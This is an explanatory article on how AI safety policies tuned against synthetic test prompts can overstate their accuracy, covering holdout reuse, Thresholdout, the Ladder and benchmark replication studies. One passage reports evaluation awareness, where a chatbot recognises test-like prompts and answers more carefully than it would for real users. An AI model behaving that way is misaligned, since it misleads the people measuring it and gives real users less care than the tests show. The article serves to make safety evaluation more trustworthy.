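# Overfitting safety policies to the synthetic data used to tune them

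## Safety policies, synthetic test data and two sources of error

A safety policy is a set of written rules on what an AI system should allow, refuse or do, together with the prompt, classifier or training that applies them. Traditionally, people label thousands of examples under the rules and use them to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. The classifier never receives the rules as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented models that take a policy and a piece of content together and return a judgement with its reasoning, so a developer can change the filter by editing the policy. OpenAI has also published ready-made policies for teenage users, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay, as prompts that developers can adapt. A company can also train a chatbot directly on the policy, so that the chatbot applies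 the rules when it answers.

A team that runs a general-purpose chatbot might draft its first policy on self-harm, telling the chatbot to talk openly about distress, point people at risk towards human help, and never describe methods. To check whether the chatbot follows the draft, the team needs test messages and a correct response to each.

### Why the test prompts are synthetic

Real messages suitable for testing a safety policy are scarce. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a team would have to read about 400,000 randomly chosen messages to find 200 with such signs. An automatic detector shortens the search but mostly finds the kinds of message it already recognises.

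Privacy further limits the supply of real test data. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, but could not share its test set of live traffic, for privacy and legal reasons. In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude models on real conversations about self-harm that people had shared through a feedback button.

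A new rule also starts with no labelled examples, which engineers call a cold start. Markov and colleagues found little public data on self-harm, so they had the language model GPT-3 write some from a template with slots for the narrator, the type of text and the writing level. Such text is synthetic, meaning that it was produced by a language model or a template rather than by a user with a purpose of their own. The team in the example can do the same and have as many prompts as it likes by the end of the day.

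From then on the prompts and the policy shape each other. The team labels 200 synthetic messages, runs the chatbot under the draft policy and reads the cases where reply and label disagree. Some of these cases reveal loose wording in the policy, which the team tightens before running the set again. OpenAI described much the same loop for GPT-4 in 2023, using a golden set, a small set of examples labelled by policy experts and treated as correct. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which engineers edit a moderation prompt, score it against a fixed golden set, and release it once it clears a preset bar. Tian and colleagues point out that a prompt edit changes a language model's decisions in seconds, whereas retraining a global workforce of human moderators is slow and costly. Because edits are so quick, engineers make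 many of them, and each one gives them another look at the same test examples.

The test changes too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading the output of language models, found that grading changed the graders' criteria. Participants had to grade outputs to discover the criteria they needed for grading. A team that reads 200 messages about self-harm will likewise find kinds of message it had not thought of, add a rule for them, and generate more to test the rule.

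### Which examples the team may look at

Suppose the team generates 600 prompts and splits them at random into three groups of 200. The team consults the first group, the development set, while revising the policy. The second group is a holdout, which the team keeps out of training and uses to check the result. If the team runs the holdout after the eighth draft, dislikes the score and goes back to editing, the holdout has influenced the policy. After several such checks, it is in effect more development data.

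The last 200 go to a colleague outside the project as a sealed test set. The colleague shows the team neither the prompts nor any scores until the policy is final. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US standards agency NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that likewise uses data model developers cannot access.

Keeping people away from the test prompts does not help if the model has already been trained on them. Contamination is the presence of test examples, or close copies, in a model's training data. It would happen here if somebody added the test prompts to the chatbot's next round of training, or posted them online where a web crawler picked them up. Templates make accidental contamination easy. Prompts built from the same template are close copies of each other, so training on one batch partly contaminates the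 next.

Another source of error is evaluation awareness, which *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. A model that can do this may behave better in a test than outside one. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the cues found in models' written reasoning, including rigid, test-like formatting and names that look made up. A message that gives a name, an age and a crisis in three tidy sentences could easily lead a chatbot to suspect a test. If the chatbot then gives its most careful answer, the team has measured a level of care that real users may not get.

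### Splitting the gap

Call the policy's score on the development set D, its true accuracy over everything the generator could write S, and its accuracy on real messages R. The team knows D and wants to know R. The difference between them splits exactly into two parts:

D − R = (D − S) + (S − R)

D − S is adaptive overfitting, the amount by which the score is too high because earlier results on the same prompts guided later choices. S − R is distribution shift, the difference caused by testing the policy on one kind of input and using it on another.

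In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used the same split to analyse why image classifiers did worse on a new test set than on the old one. They added a third term for the new set's random sampling error, since nobody observes true accuracy directly, and noted that it is unclear how to tell the first two gaps apart for a single model. They had reproduced the original image collection process as closely as they could, but could not be certain that they had matched it.

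The policy team is better placed in this respect because it owns the generator. If it reruns the same model with the same template, filters and labelling rules, the new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones. Any fall in the score beyond sampling noise is then due to adaptive overfitting. But the rerun can't be used to estimate S − R, because every new batch has the same patterns as the old one.

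Contamination can inflate either D or S. If a chatbot has memorised the development prompts, D is inflated and the score will fall on a fresh batch. Learning the template inflates S instead, so the chatbot will do just as well on the fresh batch. Evaluation awareness also raises S, as long as the generator keeps producing messages that look like tests.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared real and synthetic questions for a document-search assistant, a much less sensitive setting than self-harm. The synthetic questions were detailed, spread across the whole collection, and always answerable, because a model had written them from the documents. Real users typed short phrases and kept asking about the same few pages. Nearly half of their questions needed live information or an explicit refusal, which standard synthetic benchmarks do not test. A system could even score points from the mix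 of questions alone. One that returned the five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on the real queries and 0.233 on the synthetic ones.

The problem also arises with self-harm. OpenAI has found that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. A template for single messages that state the crisis up front will produce no such cases. Anthropic's 2025 results suggest how much the form of a test matters. On synthetic single messages with clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.7%. In conversations of several turns, the rates fell to 86% and 78%. When the models had to take over real conversations midway, the rates were 91% and 73%. These last two figures are not R, because the conversations came from older Claude models that had sometimes handled them badly. The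 test therefore measures recovery from a bad start rather than ordinary use.

Shift can also come from a difference in proportions alone. If a filter catches 90% of risky messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, about 95% of its flags are correct on a development set with equal numbers of each. Among a million real messages, of which 0.05% are risky, it flags 450 of the 500 risky ones and nearly 50,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. This would happen even if every message in the development set were realistic. Pinterest's golden set deliberately contains a larger share of rare and borderline items than the platform's traffic, and Tian and colleagues track how far the two differ with a statistic that ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

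Distribution shift can also make a policy look worse than it is. OpenAI picks test conversations about self-harm that are likely to draw a bad response, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. With a development set like that, S can be well below R.

### Twenty drafts that are all equally good

Suppose the team writes twenty equally good drafts of its policy, so that under each one the chatbot responds correctly to 80% of all the prompts the generator could write. Something similar could happen in practice. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that changing paragraphs to bullet points, or altering the punctuation, can significantly change a model's output, and *Case as Judge* (2026) makes the same point about moderation decisions on unchanged content. So two drafts that mean the same thing can fail on different prompts.

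The team scores each draft on the same 200 prompts. If every draft's true score is 80%, the standard error of a score, roughly its typical distance from the truth, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. One draft gets 78% and another 83%. If the drafts' errors are independent, the best of twenty such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or 5.3 points, above the truth. The top draft therefore scores about 85%, and the team could report a five-point improvement that is due only to chance.

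The team then generates 200 fresh prompts and scores the winner once. The expected result is 80%. A single batch of that size has the same standard error of 2.8 points, so a score of 83% would not be surprising. Synthetic prompts are easy to generate, so a larger batch is worth having. If accuracy on real messages is 70%, the development score of 85% was 15 points too high, with 5 points due to adaptive overfitting and 10 to distribution shift. The fresh batch removes only the error from overfitting, so the team's new estimate of 80% is better supported but still 10 points too high. Generating more synthetic batches would not reveal the remaining error.

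More prompts in the development set would have reduced the first error. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 1,000 items for single-turn tests and 100 for complex multi-turn ones. For twenty drafts with a true accuracy of 80%, the expected best scores are:

| Prompts in the development set | Standard error (points) | Best of 20, independent errors | Best of 20, errors correlated at 0.75 |
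|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 87.5% | 83.7% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 85.3% | 82.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 82.4% | 81.2% |

The last column is probably more realistic. Drafts of one policy share most of their wording and run on the same chatbot, so they tend to fail on the same messages. A lucky choice of prompts then raises all their scores together, and no draft stands out because of it. Picking the best draft can inflate the score only through prompts where the drafts differ. If all twenty were identical, the expected best score would be 80%.

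Between these extremes, if every pair of drafts has errors with correlation ρ, the inflation shrinks by a factor of about √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it. Two drafts with 80% accuracy and that correlation would both be right or both be wrong on 92% of prompts, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that pairs drawn from 66 image classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That much similarity between drafts would cut the five points in the example to a little over three.

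Teams usually write new drafts by reading the failures and fixing them, rather than by choosing drafts at random. Suppose each new draft adds a clause that fits one failed message and almost nothing else. Successive drafts agree on 199 of the 200 prompts, yet after twenty drafts the score has risen from 80% to 90% while true accuracy has not changed. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) analyze a related mathematical case in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. Their analyst has n samples of pure noise with d attributes each, checks whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, and combines all the answers into one model. The model's true value is zero, but its expected value on the sample is √(2/π) × √(d/n), which grows as the analyst adds attributes.

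The textbook remedy is to collect fresh data whenever a procedure has come to depend on the old data. This is often impractical with real data, but a generator can produce new data with little effort. Statisticians have also developed ways to reuse a single holdout set with formal guarantees.

### When the rules change the answer key

This arithmetic assumes that the correct answers are fixed, but for a policy they may change when the rules do. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whoever tunes the classifier, but whether a chatbot should write a story about a character who self-harms depends on what the rules say about fiction. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) call this "policy-conditioned ground truth" in *CoPE*, for which they trained a small model to label content under whatever policy it receives. For some subjects they turned one starting policy into 15 to 25 variants, so that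 the same text correctly gets opposite labels under different variants.

Changing the policy alone can have a large effect on a score. Draft 12 of the team's policy forbids all fiction about self-harm. Ten of the 200 development prompts ask for such stories, the chatbot writes them without describing any method of self-harm, and the team counts ten errors. Draft 13 permits fiction that describes no method. The chatbot's replies stay the same, but the team now counts those ten as correct, and accuracy rises from 80% to 85%.

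A fresh synthetic batch labelled under draft 13 will confirm the gain, and real messages will too if enough of them ask for stories. The team has changed what counts as correct, so this is neither adaptive overfitting nor distribution shift. The change may have been right, since a blanket ban on fiction could well be a bad rule. But the five-point gain is no evidence for draft 13, because changing a rule to match what the chatbot already does will always raise the score. The case for the draft has to rest on something else, such as the advice of clinicians or the needs of users.

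With good records, a team can at least separate gains that come from new rules from gains that come from the chatbot's behaviour. When a policy changes at Pinterest, experts relabel the existing golden set under the new rules, keep the old labels beside the new ones, and record which items changed label before anyone alters a moderation prompt. Tian and colleagues then score every model and human reviewer against the new labels only. To find the source of an improvement, a team should also score its old replies against the new labels. If the old replies score 80% against the old labels and 85% against the new ones, and the new replies score 87% against the new labels, five points came from the rules and two from the chatbot's behaviour. The holdout and the sealed set also need new labels, preferably from someone who has not seen the chatbot's replies.

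Chakrabarti and colleagues revised rules and labels together on purpose. They had a language model reword each draft policy, ran an automated labelling tool on the same texts under both wordings, and read only the items where the two labels differed. They then edited the policy and repeated this loop until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations found. This finds ambiguous wording efficiently, but it will miss any rule that the tool misapplies in the same way under both wordings, because the labels match and nobody reads those items during the loop.

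For the final test they held back both texts and policy variants. On self-harm, the model reached an F1 of 88%, level with GPT-4o, on data from their own process. They also wanted outside data, which is best suited to exposing distribution shift, but for self-harm they found none with published labelling guidelines. Outside data is hard to use without those guidelines because its labels often follow different rules, so a disagreement could mean either a bad classifier or a different policy. OpenAI had a mild form of this problem with gpt-oss-safeguard. To score that model on the test set from its own 2022 moderation research, the company had to adapt one of its current policies to account for changes since then.

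Even under one policy, experts do not fully agree on the correct labels. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If a team tunes its policy until the chatbot matches one clinician's labels almost perfectly, it has probably fitted the policy partly to that clinician's personal judgement. OpenAI uses its written guides to desired behaviour both to teach the model and to track its performance, and it cautions that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones as the guides and methods evolve.

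## The reusable holdout and the Ladder leaderboard

If a team fixes all its drafts before anyone runs the test, two standard results bound the error. Take one draft and score it on n prompts that the generator produced independently. By Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, the chance that the score misses the draft's true accuracy by more than a margin τ is at most 2·exp(−2τ²n). For several drafts, the union bound applies: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that any of k scores is off by more than τ is at most

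2k · exp(−2τ²n).

Setting this equal to a tolerable failure rate β and solving for n gives n = ln(2k/β) / (2τ²). To be 95% sure that every score is within 5 points of the truth, a team needs 738 prompts for one draft, 1,337 for 20 drafts and 2,120 for 1,000. Going from 20 drafts to 1,000 adds fewer than 800 prompts because n grows with the logarithm of the number of drafts. With the 200 prompts of the earlier example, the margin for 20 drafts is 13 points. This is wider than the average inflation of 5 points calculated above because it has to cover unlucky samples and any set of drafts.

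All of this assumes that the team wrote every draft before seeing any scores. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed draft and random prompts. If the team wrote draft 9 because draft 8 scored 78% on these prompts, a different 200 prompts might have led to a different draft 9. The union bound then has to cover every draft the team might have written if the scores had been different, as well as the twenty it did write. A score on 200 prompts can take 201 values, so there are 201¹⁹ possible score histories before draft 20, each of which could lead to a different draft. With that many candidates in the formula, the margin is 51 points, which is too wide to be useful.

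By the same count, revealing less reduces the margin. If the colleague who holds the prompts answers only "pass" or "fail" against a preset bar, there are 2¹⁹ histories and the margin falls to 21 points. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved more generally, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, that if everyone's knowledge of the holdout fits into b bits, the chance of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2ᵇ. Their SparseValidate algorithm applies this principle by answering yes-or-no questions about the holdout and stopping after a set number of failures. Their better-known algorithm, Thresholdout, sometimes releases actual scores and relies on random noise for protection.

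### How Thresholdout works

Thresholdout uses two sets of examples. Dwork and colleagues call the first the training set. For a policy team it is the development set. Only the algorithm has access to the second, the holdout. Somebody chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget in advance, and then for each draft:

1. The algorithm scores the draft on both sets and takes the gap between the two scores.
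2. It compares the gap with the threshold, adding random noise to the comparison.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the development score. The team already had that number, so it learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the gap is above the noisy threshold, it returns the holdout score plus fresh noise, and takes one unit off the budget.
5. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

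Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a draft scores 85% on the development set and 83% on the holdout, the team will usually be told 85%. If a draft scores 91% and 81%, the team will be told something like 80.6%, which uses one unit of the budget and shows that the latest fixes did not generalize.

Without the noise in step 2, a team could find a draft whose gap sat exactly on the threshold, change how the draft handled one kind of message at a time, and see whether the answer flipped. Each flip would reveal something about individual holdout prompts. With noise, a single prompt hardly changes the odds of either answer.

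### Why privacy prevents overfitting

That last property is called differential privacy. Researchers developed it for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any person in it. An algorithm is differentially private with parameter ε if replacing any one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1 + ε when ε is small. With ε = 0.05, an answer that had a 40% chance before the replacement would have between about a 38% and 42% chance after it.

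Differentially private answers limit how much the team can overfit to the holdout. The team's next draft depends on the holdout only through the answers the team has received, so if those answers are differentially private, the choice of draft is too, however the team makes it. If the generator had produced a different prompt in place of one in the holdout, the team would have written the same draft with almost the same probability. The draft should therefore do about as well on a prompt that was in the holdout as on one that was not. This is true of every prompt in the set, and therefore of the average. The expected holdout score is at most e^ε times the expected true accuracy. With ε = 0.05 and a true accuracy of 80%, it is at most 84.1%.

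In the paper that contains the pure-noise example above, Dwork and colleagues credit this version for averages to folklore among specialists. They proved a stronger version that also makes large errors improbable, which is necessary for a guarantee over very many drafts. Privacy also weakens slowly with successive answers. Their ε values at worst add up, but for small ε the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. The holdout has to grow in proportion to the number of adaptive questions if scores are exact, but only in proportion to its square root if they are noisy.

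Thresholdout improves on this because most of its answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout. In its main theorem, the team picks a margin τ and a failure rate β, sets the threshold at three quarters of τ, and scales the noise to match. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is then within τ of the true value until the team has submitted as many overfitted drafts as the budget allows. A draft counts as overfitted if its development score is off by more than τ/2. The required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the total number of drafts and, up to logarithmic factors, with the square root of the budget. Drafts that generalize therefore add little to the required size, because only overfitted drafts count against the budget. In *The reusable holdout*, a plain-language account of the method, Hardt (2015) points out that companies face the same danger when they reuse an internal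 benchmark to test improvements before deployment.

### A test with nothing to learn

Dwork and colleagues tried the algorithm on data with no signal. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random numerical attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data. Their simulated analyst measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label in both sets. It kept the attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were both larger than typical sampling noise. From these it took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and predicted the label by a vote of those 500.

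With an ordinary holdout, the resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both the training set and the holdout. The two scores agreed because the analyst had used the holdout both to choose the attributes and to score the classifier, so their agreement was not as reassuring as it would normally be. A policy team can make the same mistake without meaning to if it tries forty candidate clauses on the holdout, keeps the ones that help, and reports the combined policy's score on that same holdout.

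Dwork and colleagues then put Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, between the analyst and the holdout. Sampling noise in a single correlation was about 0.01, so for most attributes the training and holdout values differed by less than the threshold, and the algorithm returned the training value. The analyst learned very little about the holdout and built a classifier with essentially no overfitting to it. The accuracy that Thresholdout reported was valid to within its tolerance, so it could be up to 4 points off when training and holdout accuracy were close. In a second run, 20 of the 10,000 attributes were weakly but truly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

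The experiment used lower parameter values and a different kind of noise than the proof requires. It is evidence that the algorithm works in practice on one kind of problem, but it does not confirm that the theorem is useful at this sample size.

### Climbing a leaderboard with coin flips

Machine learning competitions have the same problem in public. On the competition site Kaggle, teams repeatedly submit predictions for a test set with hidden labels, and a leaderboard ranks each team by its best score so far. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how to climb such a leaderboard without learning anything about the task:

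1. Submit many answer sheets filled in by coin flips.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the majority answer among the sheets that remain.

By luck, every sheet that survives step 2 matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels that the leaderboard uses, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With k sheets and n labels, the final sheet's advantage on those labels grows in proportion to √(k/n). In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The final sheet scored clearly better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed near 50% on the other 8,000. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, but this did not stop the attack. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works whenever the rounding is no coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points here.

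The score on a small test set is much easier to inflate. On 200 prompts with two possible labels, fifty random answer sheets are enough for an apparent accuracy of about 61%. A safety team does a milder version of steps 2 and 3 when it keeps every change that raised the score slightly and then combines those changes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) found in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case inflation is smaller when there are more possible labels. Moderation decisions often have only two, "allow" and "block", which is the least favourable case.

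### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to release a new score only when it clearly improves on the best so far. The organiser sets a step size, say 5 points. If the best score is 80% and a new submission gets 84%, the organiser reports 80% again. If it gets 86%, the organiser rounds to the nearest step, reports 85%, and makes that the new best score.

The proof again counts possible histories. With a step size η, the record can rise only about 1/η times. A list of which submissions raised the record, and to what value, describes everything the participants have seen, because every other submission got the same reply as the one before it. There are then few enough histories to apply the union bound. With a suitable step, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions. This bound depends on k only through its logarithm, whereas the error under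 the ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k. However, the Ladder's error bound shrinks more slowly as n grows. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness and improved the dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). Blum and Hardt proved that no method can do better than √(log k / n), even for submissions fixed in advance.

The Ladder also withstood the coin-flip attack. Each time a lucky sheet raises the record, the next sheet is less likely to beat it, so the attacker collects few useful sheets.

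Choosing a step size in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also gave a version that calculates the step for each submission. It accepts a submission if the gain exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the example-by-example differences between the new submission and the current best. A submission that is similar to the current best therefore needs a smaller gain. On 200 prompts, if the two submissions differ in correctness on 10% of prompts, the step is 2.2 points and a gain of 3 points is accepted. If they differ on 30%, the step is 3.9 points and the same gain is rejected.

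This version is a heuristic without the formal guarantee, and it can be lenient. A draft would set a new record by fixing two of the 200 prompts without breaking any, though fixing only one would fall just short. A team that could read the failed prompts could easily write patches that pass.

Blum and Hardt tested this version on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. The contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the result shows that the Ladder doesn't harm honest competitors, but not how much it helps in practice. They also suggested that overfitting is sometimes mild without any safeguard because people are in effect running the Ladder themselves when they use a holdout only to check whether their latest attempt is well above the previous best. A later variant, in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), returns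 only one bit per submission.

### What a safety team can expect from 2,000 prompts

Most of these guarantees describe how errors shrink as the data grow. A team with a few thousand prompts needs actual numbers. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, derived explicit confidence intervals and made the constants as small as they could. Their main case is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds bell-curve noise to every score. For k adaptively chosen drafts, n prompts and a failure rate β, they proved that every answer is within

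τ = √( (1/(2nβ)) · min_λ [ (2ρkn − ln(1−λ)) / λ ] ) + (1/(2n)) · √( ln(4k/β) / ρ )

of the truth. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the bound as tight as possible, and ρ controls the noise, with a larger ρ meaning less of it. The first term covers overfitting and the second covers the noise itself, so less noise shrinks the second and inflates the first.

With 2,000 holdout prompts, 50 drafts and 95% confidence, the best choice of ρ is about 0.000025, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 7 points to every score. The two terms are then 20.1 and 14.4 points, which add up to a margin of 34.5 points. A reported accuracy of 85% would be compatible with a true accuracy of 51%.

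The table compares this with the alternatives. The Ladder row uses Blum and Hardt's proof with the most favourable step size (about 8 points for 2,000 prompts). Its margin applies only to the best score so far. The other rows follow from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

| How the team uses the holdout | Margin with 2,000 prompts (points) | Prompts needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
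| 50 drafts fixed in advance, exact scores | ±4.4 | 1,500 |
| 50 adaptive drafts, pass or fail only | ±9.8 | 7,700 |
| 50 adaptive drafts, Ladder | ±25 | 263,000 |
| 50 adaptive drafts, a separate set of prompts for each | ±31 | 76,000 |
| 50 adaptive drafts, a noisy score for each | ±35 | 95,000 |

At this scale, the noisy scores do worse than the simple method of splitting the holdout into 50 sets of 40 and using each set once. By the same formulas, adding noise becomes better than splitting at around 70 drafts, where a margin of 10 points already requires about 28,000 prompts. This fits Rogers and colleagues' conclusion that such bounds beat the simple baseline only when both the dataset and the number of rounds are large.

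Thresholdout's theoretical guarantees are no better. With the constants in its original theorem, guaranteeing a 10-point margin for 50 drafts with a budget of five would require 6.4 million holdout prompts. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, but even in the tighter bound from Rogers and colleagues, a 4-point threshold contributes 18 points to the margin at 95% confidence, before counting any noise.

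Sharper mathematics probably won't improve the Gaussian mechanism's guarantee much. Rogers and colleagues built a deliberately harmful sequence of queries and found that, with 5,000 examples, it produced errors within a factor of 2.5 of their upper bound. The bound is pessimistic for a safety team because it has to hold even against an analyst who is trying to fool the holdout. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that reused benchmarks often show less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. So a margin of 35 points means only that the theorem can't rule out 35 points of overfitting.

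Rogers and colleagues propose their own method, Guess and Check. The analyst uses one part of the data to guess a score and a margin of error, by any method, and the algorithm checks the guess against a holdout. If the guess passes, the algorithm releases it unchanged. If it fails, the algorithm gives a corrected score and has to be more conservative from then on. Only wrong guesses carry this penalty, much as in Thresholdout, but Guess and Check also gives a valid margin with each answer. In experiments with one partly adaptive sequence of queries, it answered roughly a hundred times as many queries as the best worst-case bound allowed. It began to beat the simple baselines at about 2,000 examples, so it probably offers little to a team with a few hundred prompts.

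Pass-or-fail answers look the most practical for a small test set, and limiting the number of failures narrows the margin further. If the colleague stops answering after the fifth failure, the margin with 2,000 prompts falls from 9.8 points to about 7. The method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* also gives only accept-or-reject decisions, and it divides its allowance for error among all possible decision histories.

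A team with a generator can instead stop reusing the holdout. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) relies on the plain union bound, provided that developers freeze each candidate before they collect a fresh sample to test it. Synthetic prompts make this practical, though somebody still has to check the labels. To get trustworthy scores with a margin of 5 points for only five of its fifty drafts, the team needs 1,060 fresh prompts for each, or 5,300 in all. It can develop the other 45 on the development set alone.

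With any of the reuse methods, the team must not read the holdout messages that a draft policy got wrong, because one such message can reveal more than dozens of scores. Policy writers learn a great deal from reading a draft's errors, but they have to do that on the development set.

### Guarantees about the wrong distribution

These theorems all assume that the holdout prompts are drawn independently from a single distribution, but synthetic prompts can easily fail to be independent. Suppose a model writes ten variations on each of 200 scenarios, and each draft gets either all ten variations of a scenario right or all ten wrong. The 2,000 prompts then provide only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the margin for 50 drafts fixed in advance is 14 points instead of 4.4.

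More importantly, the guarantees apply only to accuracy on the distribution that produced the holdout. In the earlier example, a large and perfectly managed synthetic holdout would give the team an accuracy estimate of 80% with a narrow margin of error, although the draft was right on only 70% of real messages.

To get a guarantee about real messages, the team has to draw the holdout from real messages. It could still tune on synthetic prompts, because Thresholdout's theorem places no condition on where the development set comes from. The algorithm would then compare each draft's score on the synthetic prompts with its score on the real messages. But with scores of 85% on the synthetic prompts and 70% on the real messages, the gap would exceed the threshold for nearly every draft and use up a unit of the budget each time. At the rate OpenAI estimated for signs of suicidal thoughts or intent,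 the team would also have to read about three million randomly chosen messages to find the 1,500 needed for 50 drafts fixed in advance.

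## Heavily reused benchmarks, from ImageNet to AI research agents

Those theorems cover the worst case. To measure how much ordinary reuse inflates a score, researchers need fresh data for a heavily reused test set. Image recognition was a natural place to look because by 2019 the field had spent almost ten years tuning classifiers on the same two benchmarks: CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand.

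### Fresh images for old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, the Tiny Images archive and the photo site Flickr. For ImageNet, they used only photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Two of the researchers did the job of the original CIFAR-10 labellers, and crowd workers checked the ImageNet photographs.

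Every model they tested did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Comparing many models helps to tell whether adaptive overfitting or distribution shift caused the drop. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so if tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. In fact they lost the least. In both cases the results lay close to a straight line:

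CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that improved from 75% to 80% on the old ImageNet set therefore improved from about 63% to 68.6% on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

A slope above 1 doesn't rule out a little overfitting. A mediocre model usually loses more points on harder images than a model with near-perfect accuracy does, so difficulty alone can push the slope above 1 and hide a small loss among the most heavily tuned models. Recht and colleagues also point out that the results would show no diminishing returns if tuning had lowered every model's score by the same number of points.

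Recht and colleagues' best evidence for distribution shift came from how they filtered photographs. Crowd workers picked the photographs in a grid that matched a label, and a photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, with average selection frequencies of 73%, 85% and 93%. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 percentage points, respectively. The choice of filter moved accuracy by about 14 points, even though all three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from Flickr. A policy team makes a similar choice when it discards synthetic prompts on which its graders disagree.

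The version with the 11.8-point drop was the one meant to match the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of that drop to noise in the matching. Recht and colleagues had estimated each photograph's selection frequency from about ten workers. The new candidates were worse on average than the photographs in ImageNet, so if 75% of workers picked a candidate, that figure was probably too high, whereas the same figure for an ImageNet photograph was probably too low. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop remained unexplained. Adaptive overfitting can account for at most some of that remainder.

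A policy team can introduce the same bias if it matches new prompts to old ones by a noisy difficulty rating instead of rerunning the generator.

### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching because the organisers usually split one test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and scores on the private part determine the winner. The public score minus the private score is a direct estimate of D − S, the part of the error due to adaptive overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compares the two scores across 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

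They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. The busiest had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public examples, and its public and private scores were almost identical. A speech recognition contest is a harder test because it had 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public examples. If anything, its top tenth of submissions scored slightly better on the private examples. In a contest about insurance purchases, the top tenth's public scores were about one point higher than their private scores.

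In most of the 34 competitions, the average gap was within two points of zero. Five had larger gaps. One of these did not split its data randomly, and the other four had very little data: 90 public examples in one, 100 and 209 private examples in two others, and about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people in the last. Roelofs and colleagues set these five aside as outliers, but they may be the most relevant cases for a policy team, since a set of 200 prompts, or of 2,000 built from a handful of scenarios, is more like them than like the typical competition. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

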